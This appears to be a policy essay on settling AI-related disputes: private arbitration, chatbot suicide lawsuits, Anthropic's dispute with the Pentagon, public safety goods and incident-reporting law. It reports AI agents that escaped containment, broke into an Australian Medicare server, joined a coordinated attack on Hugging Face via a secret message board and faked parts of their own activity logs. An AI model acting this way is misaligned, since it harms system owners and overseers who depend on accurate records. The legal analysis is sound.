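When a court orders a developer to compensate a victim's family, other developers may become more careful. The order also settles the family's dispute with the company, which has value even if no developer changes its behaviour. To settle a dispute, someone has to find out what happened, decide what the duty required, choose a remedy and close the matter so that neither side can keep reopening it. Deterrence doesn't require all of these steps. For example, a fine paid to the state may deter a whole industry without compensating the family.

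People can settle disputes in or out of court. Two well-known American studies describe people who had many reasons to quarrel but rarely sued each other.

### Cattle and diamonds

In Shasta County, California, the law on straying cattle depends on the district. Owners must pay for the damage their cattle do in "closed range" districts, but usually not in "open range" ones. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is easy, neighbours will bargain from their legal rights and end up using the land in the same way under either rule.

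In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) tested this by talking to the county's ranchers and farmers. The legal rule indeed made little difference to how they used their land, but this was because they mostly ignored it, not because they bargained over it. People in both kinds of district thought that a good neighbour keeps his cattle under control and makes up for any damage. Caplan (1992), reviewing Ellickson's later book, *Order Without Law*, noted that most people find it too expensive to learn what the law is.

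Neighbours kept rough mental accounts instead. Someone whose vegetables a cow had eaten might let it pass and expect a favour later. If one side's debts grew too large, the other complained, then gossiped, and might eventually threaten the animal. Gossip did little to control Frank Ellis, a rancher notorious for not caring what his neighbours thought. When a car hit a cow on the highway, the driver and the rancher were usually strangers with more money at stake, and they relied much more on insurers and the law.

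Diamond dealers in New York settle large disputes privately. They can make a binding sale with a handshake and the words "mazel und broche", Yiddish for "luck and blessing". According to Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), members of the Diamond Dealers Club promise when they join to take disputes to its arbitrators, who are dealers themselves and so know what a stone is worth. The arbitrators keep the outcome secret if the loser pays. If the loser doesn't, the club tells other diamond exchanges around the world, and few dealers will trade with that person again.

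American cotton merchants have run a similar system since the mid-1800s. Their arbitrators explain their decisions in writing, so other merchants can learn from each case what the rules mean.

### What ranchers have that strangers lack

These systems work because the parties expect to deal with each other again, so a cheat loses future business. News of bad behaviour also travels fast, and the group can exclude a member who ignores its decisions. The systems weaken when those conditions do. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how Indian competition, demands for political oversight and direct sales by De Beers have put pressure on the diamond trade's old networks.

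AI developers are few and deal with each other repeatedly. But they share much less information than diamond dealers do, since one developer can't easily see how another tests its models. They also have no club that a company must belong to, and a developer with chips, staff and customers could manage without its rivals' approval.

Developers could try to exclude a company that ignored an arbitrator, for example by asking chip makers not to supply it, but a court might treat that as an illegal boycott. Looser cooperation already faces a challenge under competition law. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down.

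Private arbitration is still a good way for companies to settle many of their disputes. If a developer and its auditor disagree about a fee, or a hospital and its supplier disagree about whether a model met the contract, they can choose an arbitrator who understands AI and keep their trade secrets confidential. But arbitration depends on the law when the loser refuses to pay. An international treaty, the New York Convention, obliges courts in more than 170 countries to enforce most arbitration awards.

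None of the conditions holds between a developer and a stranger whom its model injures. The stranger doesn't expect to deal with the company again, can't see its records and can't exclude it from anything. Their relationship is closer to that of the driver and the rancher on the highway.

A developer could still offer to let an independent panel decide such claims and promise to pay whatever the panel awarded. Some victims would gladly accept because a panel would be quicker than a lawsuit. But the developer would choose the panel and write its rules, and it could withdraw the offer when it faced a very large claim. Unless victims could sue instead, they would have nothing to compare the offer with and would have to accept whatever they were given.

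Companies sometimes put arbitration clauses in their terms of service, so a user may have agreed to arbitrate without noticing. These clauses have limits, however. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge recently refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration.

### The chatbot lawsuits

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She claimed that the service was defectively designed and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn of the service's dangers.

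In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. She also held that the app could count as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, along with families in several other states, and did not publish the terms.

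The settlement ended the Garcia family's dispute nearly two years after Sewell's death, but no jury decided whether the company had been careless. Other courts can read the judge's early ruling but don't have to follow it. A settlement can be the best outcome for a grieving family and still leave the next family, and other developers, unsure what the duty of care for users requires. Secret arbitrations in the diamond trade have the same weakness, but it matters less because the dealers already largely agree on what honest trading is.

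*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused the product in breach of its terms.

Many similar suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California has combined many of the state cases against the company into one coordinated proceeding, and that lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims.

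Coordinating cases in California spares judges from hearing the same witnesses repeatedly and makes contradictory rulings less likely. No one can coordinate cases across the nine states, so a court in Idaho may find a safety claim deceptive that a court in Iowa finds harmless. Separate cases let more judges consider a new problem, but a company may wait years to learn what it may say.

The courts also have to decide how far the duty extends. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Well-meaning people could disagree about whether such a duty exists, because a company that reported every alarming conversation to the police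 would betray many harmless users. Neither the company nor the victims can settle the question by consulting their own consciences, which was Kant's point about private judgment.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

At about four or five in the morning on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

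OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it wrote to an email address for public reports of security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the message nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

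OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or deleted anything. That was good news for patients, but it leaves the law with little to compensate. The possible legal actions include these:

| Who could act | On what basis | Where | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government | California's computer data access law, which covers the cost of checking a system after a break-in | California | The law requires someone to have acted knowingly |
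| Australian government | Negligence | Australia | Courts rarely compensate purely financial loss |
| Patients | Australia's right to sue over serious invasions of privacy | Australia | No sign that the agent saw their records, and the invasion must be intentional or reckless |
| Australian prosecutors | The crime of unauthorized access to restricted data | Australia | They must prove intention |

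Three of these depend on someone's state of mind, and the agent's behaviour doesn't fit that requirement well. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break into the portal. California's AB 316 rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but the government would still have to prove everything else the computer law requires.

Enforcement also depends on where a company's assets are. Suppose an Australian court ordered OpenAI to pay both damages and a penalty. California's courts can enforce foreign judgments for damages, but the statute that allows this excludes fines and penalties. Unless OpenAI chose to pay the penalty, Australia could collect it only from the company's assets in Australia.

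Social pressure had some effect. OpenAI has good reason to maintain relations with governments, and it disclosed the breach itself and offered to brief the agency. But the Australian government had no agreed procedure for finding out more or deciding what the company owed. Ministers plan to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### When a company breaks its own rules

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework. The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was therefore interpreting a rule it had written and judging its own compliance with it.

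California's SB 53 makes such promises enforceable, and in September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached it at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI published a framework in May saying it would place each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. It then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied, and pointed out that it had assessed the models under another of its policies.

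This dispute looks easier to settle than most. A judge would need to read the framework and the reports on the three models, then decide whether the promise covered publishing the tiers or only working them out. But the Midas Project can't take it to a judge, because only the state's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the attorney general is busy or prefers to negotiate, nobody else can get a ruling under the statute.

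If any citizen could sue over any sentence in a framework, companies would write vaguer frameworks and competitors would pay for nuisance suits. Limiting enforcement to one official helps prevent both, but it makes the meaning of a company's promise depend on that official's priorities.

Plaintiffs can also turn to older laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The attorney general can sue under it without showing a loss, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Since 2023, an advocacy group may qualify if it had to spend its own resources responding to the practice. That helps groups such as the four nonprofits that filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November.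 Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they want a judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models. Even if they have the right to sue, they are asking for much more than a ruling on a broken promise, and a judge may well think the decision belongs to a legislature.

California's suit against OpenAI, also from November, is closer to an ordinary dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, but that it ignored its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that courts have used against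 polluters. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the escape fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. General laws can thus cover a broken promise that a specific statute missed, though a court has yet to decide whether they cover this one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of War punished Anthropic for insisting on more caution than the department wanted, whereas in the other disputes people accuse a company of too little caution.

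Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. It refused on 26 February. These details come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

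A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere. As the law blog Notice & Comment observed, the department declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain instead of winding the relationship down through ordinary procurement. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

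This dispute meets all the conditions that let ranchers and diamond dealers manage without courts. The parties had dealt with each other repeatedly, each knew what the other wanted, and one could exclude the other from a large market. But when a diamond dealer breaks the rules, a club of other dealers decides whether to expel him, whereas here one party to the dispute excluded the other. The power to exclude settles disputes fairly only if someone independent controls its use.

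Anthropic therefore had to go to two courts. The department had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court, and each had to be challenged in a different court. A federal court in California blocked one designation in March while the case went on. In its later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that court called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

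On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department skipped the notice the law requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

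The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the statutes differ. But nine months after the quarrel began, it was still uncertain whether a company may keep safety limits in a government contract without risking a ban. Courts haven't been quick or consistent. Even so, this case should matter to anyone who would rather rely on companies' consciences than on safety statutes, because companies that act on conscience need some protection from customers powerful enough to punish them for it.

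### When the developer has the evidence

The bereaved families could often read the chatbot's messages on their children's phones, but victims of a runaway agent start with much less evidence. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its agent. Australia's government learned of its break-in from OpenAI. In both cases, the evidence of how the developer had contained its agent, and who knew the containment was weak, is in the developer's files. Most of the experts who could explain that evidence also work for developers.

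A court can order a company to hand over documents, which gossip and bad publicity can't do, but the process isn't always quick. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while admitting that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A state can afford to fight over documents for years, but a small business whose server an agent has damaged probably can't.

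Courts have dealt before with people who were harmed but couldn't identify exactly what went wrong. In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour as he walked past a warehouse. He couldn't say what the people upstairs had done wrong, but the court let his case go to a jury because barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. American product law has a similar rule, called the malfunction doctrine. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, the driver doesn't have to identify the faulty part.

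Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring this doctrine into negligence law for AI. It would apply if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people may legitimately expect. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would surely cover an agent that broke into a server, though probably not a chatbot that gave a reasonable but mistaken answer to a hard medical question.

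A plaintiff who reaches the jury can still lose, because the developer could use its test records and containment plans to try to show that it had been careful. If it stayed silent, the jury would have only the break-in to go on. The doctrine would therefore give developers some reason to keep good records, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages them from investigating risks.

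Whether the inference is sound depends on how often careful developers have the same accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer in ten is careless, and that agents escape in 20 of every 1,000 test runs at careless developers and 1 in 1,000 at careful ones. If all of them do equal numbers of runs, the chance that a given escape came from a careless developer is

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 69%.

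That is enough for a civil case, where the plaintiff has to show that carelessness is more likely than not. But if careless developers have only 5 escapes per 1,000 runs, the probability of carelessness falls to about 36%, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the escape alone would usually be wrong. The inference is easy with barrels because people have centuries of experience with them. Even careful developers of frontier models can't reliably predict what an agent will do, so the second set of numbers may be closer to the truth.

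Someone who thinks so could reply that it is careless for a developer to run agents near the internet if it can't contain them. That is a fair argument, and the doctrine would let a jury hear it. But it wouldn't help a server owner who never learns that an agent was there. Services Australia might never have known if OpenAI had not searched its old records and sent an email.

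## Providing the shared goods that AI safety depends on

OpenAI's email gave Services Australia the chance to repair its server. A full account of the break-in would also let any agency with similar software look for the same weakness, and any developer check whether its own agents might do the same thing. They could all use the account without paying OpenAI, and one agency's use would not make it less useful to the next. Economists call a benefit with both features a public good. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because people can enjoy them without paying.

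AI safety depends on at least five shared goods, some of which are more public than others.

| Good | Can the supplier shut others out? | Does one user leave less for the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of risks | Only while it stays secret | No |
| Incident records | Only while they stay secret | No |
| Independent testing | Yes, though not from results it has published | Yes for the testers' time, no for the results |
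| Common standards | Yes, if members keep the text private | No, and they often become more useful as more companies adopt them |
| Defences, such as a patch for flawed software | Yes for the patch, but not for the safety it gives the user's neighbours | No |

Testing is the easiest of these goods to sell, because a developer will pay an evaluator for tests that improve its model or reassure its customers. It has much less reason to pay for a test whose main value is to warn people it does no business with.

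A group of companies can also fund some goods through membership fees, because it can exclude companies that don't pay. But exclusion can be wasteful. If six large developers know how to stop a common attack on chatbots, keeping the method from a seventh saves them nothing and leaves the seventh's users exposed.

### Free riders and weak links

Suppose each of six developers can spend 1 on shared safety research, and each unit spent returns 0.4 to each of the six. The group gains 2.4, but the developer that paid gets back only 0.4, so it loses 0.6 whatever the other five do. As a result, no developer contributes and all end up with 0, although each would have gained 1.4 (6 × 0.4 − 1) if all had paid.

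A contract could solve part of this problem. Three developers that agree to pay only if all three do would gain 0.2 each. None would want to leave, because the deal would then collapse and it would gain nothing. But the three outsiders would gain 1.2 each without paying, and one that joined would gain only 0.6. So the deal would probably stay at three members, with half the research undone. If the members could keep the results to themselves, outsiders would gain nothing and all six developers would have a reason to join.

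A government can solve the problem by paying a little over 60% of the cost, so that every developer gains by contributing. It can also hire researchers itself, since a finding is equally useful whether it comes from a university or a developer.

Other kinds of safety depend on whoever takes the least care. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who analysed such "weakest-link" goods in 1983, imagined an island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, however high the other walls are. Similarly, if six developers have models that could help design a pathogen, strong security at five does little good if thieves can copy the sixth developer's model.

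Suppose each of six developers can spend 1 on security, and each gets 2.4 if all six spend it and nothing if any of them doesn't. A developer that is sure of the other five gains 1.4 by spending, so it needs assurance rather than a subsidy, as Alder and Birch did in their second game. Assurance is harder to get in a larger group. If a developer thinks each of the other five will independently spend with probability *p*, its expected gain from spending is 2.4*p*⁵ − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above about 84%. With a single rival, 42% would be enough.

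A general subsidy for security would go mostly to companies that would have been careful anyway, and it might still leave out a company that is close to bankruptcy and cares little about the future. The other five could pay that company to improve, but this would let companies profit from looking careless. A minimum standard addresses the least careful company directly and assures the others that their own spending isn't wasted. Someone has to be able to enforce the standard against the least willing company, which is also the one most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

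Minimum standards would work badly for safety research. A law could order every developer to spend a fixed sum on it, but some would relabel ordinary product work to reach the total. Developers also don't all need to contribute equally, as long as someone produces the good results the public needs.

### What companies and governments supply by agreement

Developers already supply some shared goods without a legal duty. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Thomas would turn into a regulator. They and charitable donors put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research. In 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The fund is small for companies that spend billions on a single model, as the free-rider argument would predict.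 Developers do far more safety research in-house, partly because it improves their products, and they publish some of it.

Independent evaluators can tell the public things about a company that people wouldn't believe from the company itself, but they need its permission to investigate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had dealt with the failure. The public still learned that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board, 700 of them had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their own activity logs. But a court would probably have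 started with the questions the evaluators had agreed not to investigate.

Governments also test models by agreement. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate their models before release. CAISI can't require developers to cooperate, but it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do.

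However, companies can also refuse access. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. A refusal stops the institute from finding out before release whether a model is dangerous.

The United States has tried to make early access more regular. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order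 expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. It also set up a clearinghouse, a shared defence through which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

The government kept the resulting framework private in August. People briefed on the contents told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. It has no clear definition of a state-of-the-art model or of a national security risk. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that had seen a hacking test could train its model to do badly on it. But a secret framework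 does little to help a small developer that wants to follow it, or a hospital that wants to know whether a model passed.

The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it appears. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation could be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described it as a system of "soft compliance". The same article reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its best models. Companies that agree to a preview after that may be responding to the government's legal powers as much as to its invitation.

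### Testing at public expense

A state can still supply a lot of testing without imposing any duty on developers. Taxes can pay for the testers and their computers. Testers can buy access to a model once it is on sale, or download it if its weights are public. They need the developer's consent only to test a closed model before release. The government can offer benefits such as free expert testing in return for that consent, or it can make pre-release access a condition of selling to federal agencies.

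The free-rider argument shows that somebody should pay for tests whose benefits spread widely, and a legislature can do that through its budget. People who favour AI legislation often move too quickly from the shortage of testing to a law that makes developers test, which needs a further premise. One possible premise is that developers will refuse access when it matters most. The British reports give this some support, but it justifies a duty to give public testers access, which is much lighter than a licensing system. Another is that safety depends on the weakest developer, which is plausible for securing model weights and containing agents but less plausible for research into how to measure a danger.

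Public testing has drawbacks. Developers might do less of their own testing if the state does it for free. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for risks that profitable companies create, though a legislature could answer that objection by charging developers a fee. A public laboratory can warn people about a serious danger it finds but can't stop the release, so it doesn't replace a duty to hold back a dangerous model.

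### Why incident reports are harder to get

A government can pay people to test a model, but money is much less useful for obtaining incident reports. If OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in May, for example, only OpenAI may know. A record exists only if the company discloses what happened, and the company risks blame by doing so.

Companies have still disclosed quite a lot, and OpenAI has kept adding cases, including the six in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. But the voluntary record has gaps. Mission Local notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to the company's agents.

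Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California subpoenaed the company in October, while it was still disclosing new incidents. The state had good reason to ask, but other developers can see that a company that came forward was subpoenaed. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that voluntary reporting exposes companies to more scrutiny than their less cooperative peers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wants a stricter law, perhaps partly for this reason, since a company that already discloses has something to gain when its rivals have to do the same.

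Suppose an honest report would save five other developers $2 million each but cost the company that files it $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The company keeps quiet, even though the others would gain $10 million. If one in five hidden incidents comes out anyway, and the company then loses the same $5 million, silence costs it $1 million on average. A fine for hiding an incident would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper. Alternatively, the law could keep reports confidential. If that cut the cost of a report to $1 million, even a small fine would make reporting cheaper than silence. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so on these invented figures it would depend heavily on confidentiality.

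### Pilots and AI developers

American aviation shows how far protection can go. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

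Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA can't punish any of them, and it removes identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an accidental violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

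This reporting is voluntary, but it works partly because of law. Pilots value the protection because a regulator could otherwise ground them. Reporting is mandatory for the worst events, and an aircraft's operator must notify federal investigators of an accident immediately.

An AI developer has no licence to lose, so it would get less from a similar offer. Its greater fear is lawsuits and bad publicity. A legislature could protect it from a regulator's fines without much effect on anyone else, but protecting it from lawsuits would deny compensation to the people its model had harmed.

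California and the European Union have chosen compulsory reporting instead.

| | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | Frontier developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What they report | Any safety problem, including near misses | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | Ten days, to qualify for protection | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report |
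| What the public sees | Individual reports without names | A yearly summary without names | No regular publication of reports |
| Use so far | More than two million reports | Unknown | At least one report, on the Hugging Face attack |

SB 53 missed the best-known incident since it took effect. An official from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena explain that it arguably didn't because three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.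 A developer may be unable to judge whether the risk is materially higher until someone has investigated, and a large part of a report's purpose is to prompt an investigation. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

It is also unclear how the law is working for the incidents it does cover. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

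The EU's duty to report serious incidents covered the attack only if the AI Act is read broadly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI products in use, before they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

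The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fill the gap by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches. The code gives signatories five days to make a first report of such a breach. Neither document binds a court. The Act may also apply only to models on the EU market, and an internal model carried out most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale on 9 July, so the incident probably falls within the rules.

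OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it also disclosed it publicly, so the report is weak evidence that the duty changed anything. A less famous case is more informative. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of free software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. LawAI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Australian break-in. The law seems to have produced less information where the duty was unclear and the public wasn't already watching.

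LawAI recommends that California require developers to report events they can observe, such as a model getting past its controls or attacking a computer by itself, even if no harm results. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered officials to propose a new definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI also recommends requiring developers to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

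A better definition would not solve the problem that United's pilots exposed in 1974, which is that warnings may not reach other companies facing the same danger. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers. LawAI wants the office to be able to send those developers confidential alerts. For now, a developer whose test environment has the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited has to learn about it from OpenAI or the press.

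## What safety statutes add and what they cost

A change to California's law could let the state's emergency office warn that developer directly. Whether legislatures should add duties like this depends on whether a feasible rule would secure the duty and whether its burdens would not exceed its benefits, which are the last two premises of the argument for law. People once had to argue about both in theory, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have rules for frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines the three state laws. A stricter bill is before Congress.

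### Making companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 makes a company's published safety policy enforceable. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

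A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it identifies catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, and protects unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It normally sends the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally every three months. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

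SB 53 largely leaves it to the developer to decide how strict its framework is. The developer must describe its danger thresholds, but the statute doesn't set any. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore have a reason to promise very little. Suppose one company, Alder, commits in its framework to having two outside laboratories test every model, while another, Birch, commits only to "consider" outside testing. If Alder uses only one laboratory because the other is busy, it breaks the law, while Birch can comply without using any.

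New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The final version adopts California's thresholds for size and computing power. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

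The main criticism of SB 53 is that nobody routinely checks whether companies comply. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law has no dedicated regulator and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

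Whistleblowers matter a great deal, but late amendments to California's AI law narrowed their protection, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team can rely on California's older whistleblower statute when reporting a breach of the law, but may have no protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

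### Giving a regulator something to police

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties don't depend on what it has promised. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's AI Office can also apply these rules to smaller models it designates. Developers of models covered by the rules must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

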